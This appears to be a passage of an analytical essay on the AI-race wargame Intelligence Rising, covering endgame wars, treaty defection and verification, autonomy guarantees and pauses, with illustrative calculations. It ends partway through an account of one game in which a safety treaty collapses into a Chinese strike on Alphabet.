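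Teams could do more to catch each other, for example by requiring rigorous audits of companies pursuing RTAI, but they rarely make this a priority. An audit would probably take up a policy action that a team could otherwise use to get ahead. The earlier free-form games don't show how teams would behave without secrecy, because they also had private actions, and espionage and secret research came up in them too. To measure the effect of allowing secret actions, facilitators would need to run otherwise similar games with and without them, or with a regular chance that rivals discover them.

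## Military strikes and war

Teams in Intelligence Rising can use military force from the first turn, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that hard power often plays no major role before the endgame, and that earlier clashes usually concern Taiwan or a naval blockade of China. The more dangerous conflicts begin when one side is about to deploy RTAI and the other tries to stop it.

### From falling stability to an attack

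Global stability falls long before most teams consider war. In the facilitators' example, it drops from 7 to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn, and at that rate it would reach zero within about three more turns. Governments mostly react to problems that AI products have already caused, and some of their players are still dealing with misinformation and data governance while companies pursue RTAI or try to automate large numbers of jobs. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, this slow pace of policy "nearly always" lowers stability. As a result, teams often enter the endgame with little stability left.

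At some point a bloc learns that its rival is close to RTAI. All teams share the same technology tree, so published research shows how many steps remain, and hacking can expose a secret project. The facilitators think RTAI would probably give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, or that other states would at least believe so. Unless a treaty already protects their autonomy, states outside the winning alliance may see deployment as a threat to their existence. The facilitators expect the trailing bloc to feel justified in attacking.

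The leader can also provoke an attack by being careless, as when China responds with force to American companies that neglect safety. But the facilitators have also "frequently" seen strong safety efforts fail in the endgame because states that were behind started a conflict to prevent a rival's permanent dominance. A team could therefore solve the technical problem of making RTAI safe and still be attacked.

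The United States and China often negotiate before they fight, especially when players portray their leaders realistically. These talks take place under time pressure and usually fail to produce a deal that satisfies both. When the teams do sign an agreement, someone often breaks it, and a cyber or military conflict follows in the last minutes of the game.

The attacker is usually a bloc, either China and its company or the United States and one of the American companies. Both sides attack, so the pattern doesn't come only from how the mostly Western players imagine China.

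### How often each outcome occurs

The facilitators describe the frequency of these outcomes in words that are hard to compare.

| Outcome | The facilitators' wording | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Last-minute talks fail to satisfy both states | "usually" | How many games reached such talks |
| The runner-up attacks to stop the front-runner | "in quite a few games" | How many attacks were military |
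| A conflict ruins a strong safety effort | "frequently" | How many games had such an effort |
| Teams deploy troops, fight or use autonomous weapons | "sometimes" | How many games had each |
| A team uses nuclear weapons | "in a few games" | Who used them, and whether they struck first |
| Computing power is the main reason for China's actions towards Taiwan | "around a third of the most recent games" | How many games count as recent |

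The facilitators' example of a runner-up's attack is a cyber operation by China and Tencent against Alphabet's project, so the phrase "quite a few games" is not a count of wars. Axios reported more cautiously that governments that see themselves falling behind "sometimes resort to military action".

The facilitators say that running the games has made them significantly more worried about a direct military conflict over AI. Their impression is informed, but they designed the game and decided what happened in it, so their worry is not independent evidence that such a conflict is likely.

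### Taiwan and the chip supply

Computing power becomes a major source of conflict in most games, and much of it depends on chips from the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). China may blockade Taiwan or disrupt its exports, which slows research by American companies. It may also invade, as the facilitator warned in the Paris game that TIME described, and seize TSMC's factories.

In around a third of the most recent games, computing power was the leading reason for China's actions towards Taiwan, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that in these games the Chinese military went on to invade and take control of TSMC's factories. They don't specify how many of the 43 games they count as recent. The figure isn't an overall rate of invasion, because it leaves out any game in which China moved against Taiwan mainly for another reason, such as nationalism. It also doesn't measure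 how often the United States fought to defend the island.

A seizure significantly sets back American and other Western companies, because they can then buy chips only from factories elsewhere. China may gain computing power if it can restart production. The facilitators think their games may have understated the damage to the West. They had assumed that TSMC's Arizona factories would be running by 2026 or 2027, but when they wrote the study they expected delays until 2028 and much less capacity than in Taiwan.

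Even so, they describe hard power around Taiwan as important but generally not a "game changer". Disruptions to the chip supply tend to slow AI progress without stopping it, presumably because companies keep the chips they already have. Under the dice rules, for example, a team that rolls four dice for a research project has about an 80% chance of at least one success. If it loses half its research capacity and rolls two, the chance falls to about 56%, so it will probably still finish the project within two turns.

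A fight over chips does not decide the game, because somebody can still reach RTAI first. In one of the facilitators' examples, China blockades Taiwan's chip exports and the United States retaliates. The two sides contain the escalation, but global stability falls and they trust each other less, which makes an agreement harder to reach when RTAI arrives. Taiwan may therefore matter more as a cause of later conflict than the facilitators' description suggests.

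### Autonomous and nuclear weapons

The technology tree includes autonomous weapons, which teams sometimes use once fighting begins. American companies that develop them in a deal with the government often do so in secret. Gruetzemacher and colleagues consider these weapons inherently destabilising and say that they can also cause problems earlier in the game.

Players used nuclear weapons "in a few games", as the most extreme result of a large gap in hard power. That is not enough evidence to conclude that runners-up often open with a nuclear strike. In one online game, the American president used nuclear weapons in response to a Chinese strike on Alphabet. The facilitators also warn that a major theft of AI secrets is one of the most likely triggers for a full conventional or nuclear war late in the race.

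The nuclear endings in these games are worth examining even if they seem far-fetched. Avin and colleagues cite research by DeWeerd, who found that readers tended to reject predictions that differed from their own, even though they would accept the same events once they had happened. This finding doesn't show that nuclear endings are likely.

### The runner-up's choice

A simple calculation can show why a runner-up might attack. Suppose it values stopping its rival at *S* and living under the rival's RTAI at *L*. An attack succeeds with probability *q* and costs *C* whether or not it works. If the runner-up does nothing, it gets *L*. If it attacks, its expected value is *qS* + (1 − *q*)*L* − *C*. Attacking is therefore better when

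*q*(*S* − *L*) > *C*.

This is an illustration and not a rule of the game. The numbers below are made up.

| Situation | *S* | *L* | *q* | *C* | *q*(*S* − *L*) | Does attacking pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50 | 0 | 0.5 | 20 | 25 | Yes |
| Life under the rival's RTAI looks better | 50 | 20 | 0.5 | 20 | 15 | No |
| The attack is less likely to work | 50 | 0 | 0.3 | 20 | 15 | No |
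| The attack costs more | 50 | 0 | 0.5 | 30 | 25 | No |

The last three rows correspond to ways of preventing an attack that the political scientist Karl Mueller describes in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). A leader can reassure its rival, for example by sharing technology, which raises *L*. It can also harden or hide its facilities, which lowers *q*, or threaten retaliation, which raises *C*. Threats work poorly against sabotage and cyber attacks because the victim may not know who was responsible.

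The runner-up decides using its own estimates of these values, which may be wrong. Mueller stresses that leaders act on what they believe about AGI, regardless of what the technology can do. Fear that a rival is about to gain a decisive advantage could therefore lead to a preventive attack even if no such advantage is possible.

Most players seem to treat *L* as very low in the endgame. The facilitators, by contrast, have become more willing over the years to accept a Chinese victory, as long as Western states keep their autonomy, because they consider this far better than a global catastrophe. A runner-up who shared that view would find fewer attacks worthwhile.

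### Why the leader cannot simply buy peace

The inequality explains why a runner-up might prefer an attack to doing nothing, but not why the two sides fail to make a deal. In the starting example, the leader could prevent the attack by making life under its RTAI worth more than 10 to the runner-up. This might be much better for the leader than a 50% chance of losing its project.

The political scientist James Fearon raised this puzzle about wars in general in *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995). He points out that war is costly, so two rational states should be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. Suppose they are disputing something worth 100, the stronger state has an 80% chance of winning a war, and fighting would cost each of them 10. War is then worth 70 to the stronger state and 10 to the weaker one, so any division that gives the stronger state between 70 and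 90 is better for both than war.

One reason states may still fight is a commitment problem, in which one side would later have an incentive to break a deal that both would prefer to war. Fearon uses this to correct the usual explanation of preventive war, that a declining state attacks because it expects to be weaker later. The change in power isn't enough to explain the war, because the rising state could offer concessions to avoid being attacked while it is still weak. The commitment problem is that it may withdraw them once it is strong.

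RTAI creates a severe version of this problem. The leader may sincerely promise to respect the runner-up's autonomy, but after deployment the runner-up may be unable to enforce the promise. Suppose the leader offers terms that would raise *L* from 0 to 20, and the runner-up thinks the leader will keep its word with probability *k*. The offer is worth 20*k*. At the starting values, it prevents the attack only if *k* is at least 0.5. A more generous offer would help, but it would also give the leader more reason to break its promise later. The speed of the change makes the problem worse, because a slower shift in power would let the two sides make small concessions and see whether each was honoured.

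Fearon argues that rational states may also fight because they have private information about their strength or resolve and reasons to misrepresent it. In the game, a leader that fears an attack would claim to be far from RTAI whether or not this was true. Its rival would therefore have little reason to believe the claim, and might attack a project that was far from completion. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies both explanations to the period before one state develops superintelligence, and gives more weight to the commitment problem.

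The theory fits the game's endings well, but it may not explain all of them. Fearon wrote about rational leaders who weigh the damage from fighting, whereas the facilitators call runners-up who attack "bad losers", and some of these players may attack simply because they dislike losing.

The victory conditions also add a cause of war separate from the commitment problem, because they give a rival's success no value and so make the prize indivisible. A player who follows them strictly places no value on any promise about life under the rival's RTAI, even if the rival is certain to keep it. Fearon considers indivisible prizes a less convincing explanation for real wars, because states can usually compensate each other or link one dispute to another. Some attacks in the game may therefore come from a scoring rule that has no close equivalent in international politics.

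Fearon also disputes how bad the runner-up's position would be, arguing in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues that AGI would not end the mutual vulnerability of nuclear powers. A state could not test a disarming first strike or a perfect defence in real conditions, and its opponent could use decoys, move weapons unpredictably, disconnect systems from networks or find other ways to deliver a bomb. Even a state with a huge economic and military lead could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. If he is right, *L* would be well above zero for both China and the United States, and a preventive war would be a mistake. The facilitators' players mostly behave as if he were wrong, which supports Mueller's concern about what leaders might believe but doesn't refute Fearon's argument.

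### Why war never improved an endgame

Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that military conflict "never improves endgame scenarios" and generally makes the safe deployment of RTAI less likely. They argue that attacks destroy data centres and reduce the supply of AI researchers, and that the lost work may include safety research. They add that the surviving teams have a strong incentive to deploy quickly because they don't know what their enemies will do next.

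A strike could still do some good if it stopped an unsafe system and a much safer one followed. Suppose, again for illustration, that the leader's system has a 70% chance of being safe. A strike has a 50% chance of stopping it, but if the strike fails, the leader rushes and the chance of safety falls to 50%. The strike would improve the overall odds only if the system built after a successful attack had more than a 90% chance of being safe. That seems unlikely after a war has damaged safety research and given every surviving team a reason to hurry.

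The facilitators' observation is strong evidence that players don't use the time a strike gains them to make RTAI safer, but weaker evidence about what such a delay could achieve. Strikes tend to come in the last turn or two, when hardly any time is left for repairs, negotiation or more safety research. A ten-year delay might be valuable in reality, but its benefits can't appear in a game that ends after the next roll. The games that ended in war had also usually been going badly beforehand, and nobody could replay them without the attack to see whether they would have ended better.

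### Whether the rules make attack too easy

Intelligence Rising makes it easy for teams to attack. Its briefing slides list militarised action as an ordinary use of hard power and mention no requirement beyond using one of the team's two policy actions. A blockade or a missile strike can therefore use the same number of actions as a recruitment drive. The facilitators describe extra rolls for nationalising an American company, but no comparable check on starting a war.

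The timing also favours the attacker, because the victim can't respond until the next turn. An attacker who strikes on the last turn suffers retaliation only if the facilitator includes it in the story.

Falling global stability should restrain the front-runner more than the runner-up, which is the team most tempted to attack. Everyone loses if the score reaches zero, but a runner-up that expects its rival to win already expects to lose. For a player who cares only about winning, *L* is zero and *C* is very small, so almost any chance of success is enough. The dice make that chance considerable. At the starting values in the table above, attacking is worthwhile when *q* is above 0.4, which takes two dice rather than one.

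Real decisions about war also involve many people who can object or refuse. The facilitators mention Vasili Arkhipov and Stanislav Petrov, Soviet officers whose decisions probably prevented nuclear conflict during the Cold War. A team of two or three players has no such officers under its command. Even in the 2019 version, the head of state and defence minister had no foreign or finance minister to argue for other options.

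The ease of attacking only partly explains why teams go to war. The rules for using force are the same on every turn, so if ease were the main cause, teams would fight throughout the game, and they usually don't. The stakes, however, rise sharply as RTAI approaches. Many players also treat military force as a more serious step than hacking, which suggests that they bring some real-world restraint to the game. In addition, an attack uses one of a team's few policy actions.

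The rules probably make war more common than it would be among real governments with the same fears, although the games can't show by how much. Facilitators could test this by making a military attack use up budget as well as an action, requiring a roll for domestic consent, and always playing one more turn after a strike so that the victim can respond. If runners-up still attacked about as often, fear of a rival's RTAI would explain the attacks better than how easy the current rules make it to attack.

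## Treaties, pauses and defection

Teams that fear an attack or an unsafe system can try to negotiate. Gruetzemacher and colleagues list international agreements among the recurring themes of Intelligence Rising, but they mention only "the few games with an agreement to slow/jointly develop RTAI" and say that defections are common in those games.

### Four kinds of agreement

Teams can make much more limited agreements than a treaty to slow RTAI. The table lists four kinds of agreement, although a single treaty can combine several.

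| Agreement | What the parties promise | What remains unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-research pledge | To do, share or coordinate safety research | Everyone can keep racing |
| Limit on capability research | To slow or stop work that brings RTAI closer | A party can continue in secret |
| Joint development | To build RTAI together | Partners must share their best research and agree on how to use the system |
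| Autonomy guarantee | To let rival states keep their own governments and values after RTAI | The winner may break its promise |

A safety-research pledge requires the least of teams, because none has to give up a lead. Some teams will contribute little and use what the others produce. Gruetzemacher and colleagues expect this outside the game too, but still think such agreements are worth having if some parties are willing to fund the research. A leader with a 0.9 chance of a safe system might fund it, because raising a runner-up's chance from 0.5 to 0.8 would raise the chance that both systems are safe from 0.45 to 0.72. Some teams may keep their safety research private, because publishing it can reveal how they build their most capable systems.

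Parties give up more when they agree to limit capability research. In the facilitators' example, Microsoft signs a treaty not to advance the most capable AI until all the safety research is complete, then secretly continues advancing it. Because the rules don't allow idle AI talent, a team that stops capability research has to move its researchers to safety work or to products based on existing technology. The team keeps its staff and can restart capability research quickly.

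Gruetzemacher and colleagues mention the Large Hadron Collider and the International Space Station, which many countries built together, as models for joint development. Such a project would leave no front-runner to attack. But the Intelligence Rising briefing slides list no shared victory, so the facilitator would have to decide what the partners' success was worth.

Teams in the games before 2020 also agreed to restrict some destabilising uses of AI. Avin and colleagues found that such restrictions, together with cooperation on safety, were often necessary for every player to get a good outcome, though they called these results preliminary.

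### How the defection check works

The defection check is an optional rule for testing a treaty. In the facilitators' example, the American and Chinese governments lead an agreement that the companies support. The facilitator then asks each party in secret whether it complies or tries to defect, and indicates how easy defection would be, which depends on how much effort the parties put into verification. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, at least one team with significant research resources usually defects.

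A treaty can fail this often even if most players keep their word. Suppose four parties each have a 0.8 chance of complying and decide independently. The chance that all four comply is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41.

Suppose four parties sign a treaty and each independently has a 0.8 probability of complying. At least one party then defects 59% of the time, although the average number of defectors is less than one. For the treaty to have an even chance of holding, each party would need a compliance probability of about 0.84, and for a 90% chance, about 0.97. These numbers are illustrative and don't estimate how often players cheated.

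A treaty usually has to last more than one turn. If the same four parties make a fresh, independent decision in each of three turns, the chance that nobody ever defects falls to about 7%.

Independence is a strong assumption. The parties may share a reason to trust or doubt the treaty, even though they answer in secret and can't respond to one another's answers. If they always complied or defected together, the chance of full compliance in a single check would be 0.8. If no two parties ever defected at the same time, it would be 0.2. With real players, the chance is probably higher than the 0.41 that independence implies, because a team that expects others to cheat has more reason to cheat itself.

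Whether a treaty survives defection also depends on who defects. It might survive cheating by a team with little AI talent, because that team probably couldn't finish RTAI alone. A team with a lot of talent gains far more from cheating, and the others need its compliance most.

### How verification makes cheating harder

Verification can deter a party from cheating. Suppose a party gains *B* if it cheats without being caught and loses *P* if the others catch it, which happens with probability *d*. Cheating pays when

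(1 − *d*)*B* > *dP*,

so the chance of detection has to be at least *B* / (*B* + *P*) to deter it. If *B* is 30 and *P* is 20, a 60% chance of detection is enough. Close to RTAI, the gain from cheating might be 80, and the required chance rises to 80%. Inspections that were good enough for an early treaty may therefore be too weak for the endgame. On the last turn, the other parties have little time left to punish anyone, so *P* may be close to zero and even very good inspections may not deter a cheater.

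Verification can also make attempts to cheat fail. If inspectors stop half of all attempts, each party in the earlier example has a 0.1 chance of cheating successfully instead of 0.2, and the chance that nobody succeeds rises from 0.41 to 0.66. If inspections also raise each party's probability of complying from 0.8 to 0.9, the chance that nobody succeeds reaches 0.81. In the game, the facilitator judges how easy it is to defect, and these calculations are not part of the rules.

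Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't say what counts as effort on verification, but it presumably includes detailed negotiation and policy actions. A limit on capability research would be hard to verify because it restricts how teams assign their AI talent, and the rules let teams hide those assignments.

The facilitators want verification protocols to cover companies as well as states, because a government can honour a treaty while one of its companies breaks it. They also suggest that governments consider regulating AI hardware manufacturers and states' own research. Inspections limited to private AI companies would miss a secret government project.

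### What helps teams agree

Avin and colleagues found that players reached agreements more easily when they leaned towards cooperative strategies, when they started cooperating early and kept expanding that cooperation, or when they recognised a common threat. The threat could be a dangerous technology that was nearly finished or a major accident that had already happened.

Starting negotiations early helps because trust takes time to build and the game is short. A treaty that takes six years to negotiate uses up at least half the game. Early on, nobody knows which team will pull ahead, so a limit on research sets each side back by roughly the same amount. The parties also have time to make small promises and see whether the others keep theirs before they risk anything important.

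But early cooperation doesn't always last. Gruetzemacher and colleagues sometimes see governments take strong action on AI safety early in a game and then move on to other goals. They worry that real governments might do the same and return to the issue only after a serious accident.

Teams can recognise a common threat most easily late in the game, when an unsafe system is nearly ready and they have the least time to act. The facilitators recommend that states and companies start by agreeing on the risks they share, especially the extreme ones. This could make the danger feel real before the endgame.

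Players who want to cooperate help, but they aren't enough to secure a treaty. In at least 39 of the 43 games, some of the participants worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so, yet treaties to slow or share RTAI were rare.

State control over companies may make more difference. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that teams usually achieve cooperation only through intervention from the top, such as nationalisation or a public-private partnership. One reason may be that state control reduces the number of parties that can defect separately. In the example where each party complies with a probability of 0.8, four independent parties all comply 41% of the time. If China and its company decide together, there are three parties and the figure rises to 51%. If the American side also does this, there are two parties and the figure is 64%.

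This assumes that a bloc is as likely to comply as a single party. A government that controls its leading company can enforce a treaty more reliably, but it can also use the company to cheat and hide the project. Even in the few games that combined nationalisation with international agreements, deception could make the agreements break down, followed by a steep fall in global stability and cyber or military conflict in the endgame.

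### What breaks agreements

Many agreements come too late to work. Teams that negotiate in the endgame have only minutes to draft a treaty and no time to design inspections, so defection is easy. They also know that a cheater will face few consequences because the game is almost over.

Companies that never signed a treaty can still undermine it. Only two companies have teams in the usual game, but the facilitator can introduce other developers as unexpected events or announce that somebody has independently made a research breakthrough. In one online game, all four teams accepted limits on capability research, then learned that companies they didn't control were still advancing. Such news makes restraint look pointless, because a signatory can reason that someone will build RTAI anyway and that a careful team should get there first.

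The possibility of secret research harms a treaty even when no team is doing any. An honest team can't easily prove that it has no hidden project, and its rivals have good reason to suspect one in a game where most teams deceive each other. A suspicious team could hack its treaty partner to find out, but the hack would look like a hostile act. If the hackers found nothing, they still couldn't be sure they had looked in the right place.

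### How American elections affect treaties

American elections happen every two turns, so a game usually has two or three. A treaty that the United States signs early will probably have to last through at least one.

American teams are frequently preoccupied with domestic politics, which can keep them from pursuing a treaty. In the turn before a presidential election, they may use all their policy actions to help the president or the president's party win, leaving none for a treaty. AI can be an election issue as early as the first or second turn, but it decides an election in only a few games, and then near the end of the game.

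When the presidency changes parties, the American team often abandons its earlier strategy in the following turn. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that a change from a Democratic to a Republican president is "usually very disruptive to trust and agreements" and tends to end badly for the world. The effect can be worse late in the game if AI has become a major political issue. They report no similar pattern for the reverse.

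The rules create the election, but the players decide what the new president does. The players who negotiated the treaty must then portray a successor who may reject it, and how they do so largely determines how disruptive the election is. Even American players struggle to switch quickly between presidents of different parties. The facilitators think the variety of portrayals reflects how uncertain the real effects would be. The players tended to be young, educated and affluent Europeans and North Americans, so the pattern may partly reflect what such people expect from a Republican president.

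The rule also treats the two countries differently. China has no scheduled change of leadership, and the facilitators describe it as relatively stable and predictable in play. A Chinese team can therefore reasonably ask how long an American promise will last. If each election has a 50% chance of changing the party in power, and a new party has a 50% chance of leaving the treaty, the treaty survives one election 75% of the time and two elections 56% of the time, even if nobody cheats.

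Gruetzemacher told Axios in 2025 that AI safety can sometimes remain a priority if it is part of a broad definition of national security. A treaty that both Democrats and Republicans consider good for American security may be more likely to survive a change of government than one associated with a single president.

### Why autonomy guarantees matter

A runner-up can fear living under a rival's RTAI even if the system is safe and obedient, and a safety treaty doesn't address that fear. Gruetzemacher and colleagues came to believe that when one RTAI system is likely to dominate, an agreement that protects the autonomy of both democratic and non-democratic governments is critical. More generally, they say such guarantees are "often a necessary condition for optimal outcomes". If the runner-up believes the guarantee, it has less reason to attack.

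Each side must accept that a form of government it opposes will continue indefinitely, even if it wins the race and could change that.

The facilitators give a hypothetical example in which China promises that, if it develops RTAI first, it will let Western states build their own, perhaps with some restrictions. Because China could break this promise after winning, the facilitators think the two sides would need to work together on technical measures, built into the AI systems, that make the agreement binding. They would also need overseers to check that the developers had installed these measures.

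This would require each side to open its most sensitive national security project to the other, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues call unprecedented. A front-runner has reason to refuse, because inspectors might learn enough to copy its work. A runner-up that can't inspect the system has little reason to trust the guarantee. Even if inspections succeed, the winner could later change the system or build another without the safeguards.

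The parties would also have to agree on what autonomy means, because a state might keep its government and borders but depend on a rival for the most important technology in the world. The facilitators expect a well-aligned Chinese system to follow many of the Chinese government's principles, including censorship and close oversight of citizens. If China decided that it would lose too much by allowing independent Western RTAI, Western states might have to use the Chinese system and accept its limits. Other countries would face a similar problem with an American system.

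Existing territorial disputes make this harder. A promise to respect every state's autonomy raises the question of Taiwan, whose sovereignty China disputes. The facilitators also mention the conflict between North and South Korea and Russia's efforts to annex territory. Governments might refuse a treaty that required them to give up such aims. Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't know whether the danger from AI would make these conflicts easier to resolve.

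The best time to negotiate a guarantee is probably before anyone knows who will win, because each bloc is then protecting itself in case it loses. A clear front-runner no longer needs that protection, although it would still benefit from avoiding an attack.

The evidence for autonomy guarantees is fairly indirect. The facilitators have good reason to think that safety agreements alone don't remove the motive to attack, because players attacked projects with strong safety efforts. But the facilitators don't report how many games had an autonomy guarantee or whether those games ended better. The victory conditions also give no value to a loser's independence, which may make guarantees look weaker than they would be in reality.

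### Why pauses helped although no team delayed deployment

Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that deciding to pause before reaching AGI or CAIS "frequently results in better outcomes". Pausing gave teams time to verify safety before capabilities advanced too far, and often prevented a catastrophe. But no team in their games held back a finished RTAI system because of imminent safety concerns.

These findings are compatible because pausing early is less risky than delaying a finished system. A team that pauses early as part of an agreement gives up some progress, but so do its rivals. Nobody has a finished system yet, and the team can resume if the others cheat. A team that delays a finished system usually does so alone, at the end of the game, when a rival might deploy first, steal the system or attack.

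Suppose a team can deploy now with a 0.7 chance of being safe, or wait one turn and raise that chance to 0.9. If a rival deploys first, which happens with probability *r*, the team gets nothing. Waiting gives the team a 0.9 × (1 − *r*) chance of a safe victory, so it is better only if *r* is below about 0.22. The examples below assume that a rival who cheats on a treaty has a 0.5 chance of deploying first.

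| Situation | Chance that a rival deploys first | Chance of a safe victory if the team waits |
|---|---|---|
| No treaty, close race | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Treaty with three other parties, each complying with probability 0.8 | 0.27 | 0.66 |
| The same treaty, with compliance raised to 0.9 | 0.14 | 0.77 |
| Treaty with one rival bloc that complies with probability 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.81 |

Deploying at once gives a 0.70 chance, so the team should wait only in the last two cases. A weak treaty improves the team's chance if it waits, but not to above 0.70. Better verification, or fewer parties, can make waiting the better strategy even for a team that wants only to win. This also explains how a player could sincerely support a pause early in the game and refuse to delay later.

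Teams in games with a successful pause might also never face the choice the facilitators describe. If the game ends while research is still paused, no team has a finished system to hold back. If the pause ends after good safety research is complete, the team that deploys may no longer have an imminent concern.

The benefit of pausing is hard to measure from these games because few had an agreement to slow or jointly develop RTAI, and the players who managed to agree may have been more cooperative in other ways. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call such caution "perhaps less realistic". In a separate exercise with different rules, humans also won easily after a successful US-led pause, but that scenario began with an unusually competent and worried American government.

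The parties to a pause must also decide who will build RTAI when it ends. If they have used the time only for safety research, the runner-up may still fear the winner, and the front-runner may still want to deploy before anyone can stop it. They would have to agree on autonomy or joint development before research resumes.

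## One game from safety treaty to nuclear attack

In one online game of Intelligence Rising, the teams agreed to stop most research on more capable AI, yet the game ended with a Chinese attack on California and an American nuclear strike. Two people played the US government, and China, Tencent and Alphabet had one player each. The facilitator, Ross Gruetzemacher, wrote an account of the game afterwards, as did the China player, the Alphabet player and one of the US players.

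The accounts don't give a date, but the game probably took place in early 2021. The China player expected the others to come from the fifth AI Safety Camp, a programme that brings people together online to try AI safety research. *How teams went about their research at AI Safety Camp* lists the Alphabet player on a team at a four-month virtual camp, and *AI Safety Camp*, a list of forum posts, dates a retrospective on the fifth camp to September 2021. The game therefore probably took place during the period of the facilitators' study and may be one of the 43 games.

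This is a single game, which Gruetzemacher called the most interesting and entertaining he had run since moving online. The accounts are useful for seeing how particular rules and choices led to a war, but not for estimating how often that happens.

### China's secret cyber build-up

The China player had played before and came with a plan to take a hard line on national security, appear cooperative and secretly build up strength. The player first meant to build up AI capability but switched to cyber power in the first turn, because others would struggle to trace the build-up and China started with 5 points to the US team's 4.

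That small advantage was valuable because a three-point lead in cyber power could win the game. If no rival rose above 4, China needed only two more points. The alternative was to overtake Alphabet on the technology tree, but Alphabet had far more AI talent.

In public, China used 4 points of soft power to express concern about the speed of AI progress. It asked the United States and Alphabet to share intellectual property and their approaches to building AI, and warned that it would otherwise have to focus on its own capabilities. The China player later wrote that this diplomacy also distracted the Americans from the cyber build-up. China's dice rolls failed in the first two turns. According to Gruetzemacher, though, it had committed so many resources that it still gained recurring benefits and eventually a powerful cyber lead.

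### The Singapore Agreement

The US team wanted an international institution that would speed up safety research and block research on new capabilities. The first step was a modest pledge to publish all safety results. The teams then negotiated the Singapore Agreement, named after the voice channel where they did most of the talking. Under it, the United States would police capability research at Alphabet, China would do the same at Tencent, and all safety research would be public. The victory conditions did not reward any of this, and the US player wrote that the only motive was thinking that cooperation was "cool".

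The accounts differ on when the agreement took effect. The US player remembered all four teams signing by the second or third turn, while Gruetzemacher described efforts lasting six years, or three turns. The Alphabet player remembered a round in which the teams worked out the details but didn't sign. There were at least two drafts, so the players may be describing different versions. The Alphabet player, writing a few days after the game, also warned that some events might be in the wrong order.

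China bargained for more AI talent for itself and Tencent, expecting the US players to make concessions for the sake of safety. It also gave up some cyber points to monitor Tencent, which helped win American support. The first draft of the treaty said that China would also sign a no-hacking agreement and sacrifice 1 more point of cyber power. After talks with Alphabet, the US player asked the China player to post an amended draft quickly, and the new version left out that line. The US player signed under time pressure without noticing the omission.

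The China player called this a "sneaky example" but also said they had neglected to copy the line and hadn't foreseen the opportunity. It is therefore unclear how deliberate the omission was. It let China keep the point, and other countries could not later accuse China of breaking a promise not to hack.

The US team believed the agreement would halt capability research. At the end of the turn, Gruetzemacher explained that companies without a team in the game, such as Sony and OpenAI, would keep advancing. Alphabet and Tencent both used soft power to press other companies to stop, but some continued. The agreement now meant that Alphabet would fall behind competitors that had not joined it.

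Tension around Taiwan nearly ended the cooperation. China's military posturing led to a severe clash in the South China Sea. Gruetzemacher announced that each side had sunk one of the other's ships and ruled out further AI negotiations for that turn. The China player then had to announce that China would back down. According to Gruetzemacher, the conflict cooled quickly because the safety agreement could only move forward in peacetime. The treaty gave both sides a reason to stop fighting, though he had made that link explicit by suspending the negotiations.

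### The American decision to overlook a breach

The US team then discovered that China was close to a decisive lead in cyber power. The United States or Alphabet could keep China from winning by completing autonomous cyber weapons, a project on the technology tree. But the project counted as capability research, so Alphabet could pursue it only if the US team ignored its own treaty.

The US player agreed to ignore the breach of the agreement. Because a team had to hold its lead for a full turn, the Americans had a short time to respond, and they used it to protect their chance of winning. Under the victory conditions, a Chinese victory was worth no more to them than a global disaster. The player later regretted the decision and wrote that the US should have demanded much more in return for breaking the agreement.

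The team may have needed very little extra cyber power. China later attacked with 7 points, three more than the US team's starting score. The accounts don't give every team's score at the time of the attack. Gruetzemacher suggested that Alphabet had more cyber power than the US government. But if China had 7 points and its strongest rival had 4, one more point for that rival would have blocked the win. At those scores, the missing no-hacking clause would also have blocked it by reducing China's score to 6.

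The US team could have tried to buy that point with its own budget without asking Alphabet to break the treaty, although it might not have had enough money or rolled well enough.

### Alphabet's open move towards AGI

Alphabet used the exemption to research human-level decision-making by AI agents, the advance that unlocked AGI. Gruetzemacher wrote that Alphabet violated the agreement "unilaterally", but according to both American accounts, the government had agreed to ignore a breach. The government and Alphabet disagreed over the scope of the breach, as the US player had accepted research on cyber weapons only.

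The Alphabet player worried about China's cyber power and the companies outside the treaty, and expected somebody to build transformative AI eventually. Alphabet had the most AI talent and had done the most safety research, so the player thought Alphabet should be the one to build it. The company had also persuaded the US team to put all its talent into coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal for AI to act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought more carefully. Alphabet thought it had a reasonable chance of passing the safety check, so the treaty's emphasis on safety made racing look more acceptable.

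Two misunderstandings then hurt Alphabet. The player wanted to do the research secretly but didn't understand how secret actions worked, and so did it in the open. Gruetzemacher ruled that Alphabet could not make the work secret after assigning its talent. The player also thought this research would be enough to produce AGI, but another step remained. As a result, Alphabet's rivals could see what it was doing and had time to stop it.

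The US player realised what was happening about two minutes before the turn moved on, but the team had already used both of its policy actions. Alphabet could still start the project because teams assign AI talent separately from those actions. The player thought too late of announcing a military takeover of Alphabet anyway and letting Gruetzemacher decide whether to allow it.

### The Chinese attack and the nuclear response

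Gruetzemacher narrated a furious reaction to the breach. Other countries united against the United States. At home, both the left and the right protested, and there were riots and terrorism. The Republican politician Tom Cotton won the game's presidential election, largely because of the crisis.

China had several reasons to attack. If Alphabet finished AGI, China would lose whether or not the system was safe. The broken treaty gave China a defensible justification, and an attack would weaken its main rival. In the terms used for other games, China was the runner-up in AI research but the front-runner in cyber power.

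The China player at first considered only anonymous cyber attacks. In a private call, Gruetzemacher said that other countries would condone military force. China then publicly used 3 points of hard power to strike Alphabet and 7 points of cyber power to damage its servers and block an American military response.

This was probably Gruetzemacher's most important intervention. He may have been giving his honest view of how the world would react, and someone has to speak for countries that no player represents. But he removed a major uncertainty before the China player committed to the attack. A real Chinese government could not have known in advance that the world would accept a strike on American soil. The China player had earlier imagined invading the United States, but without this assurance might well have stayed with a cyber attack.

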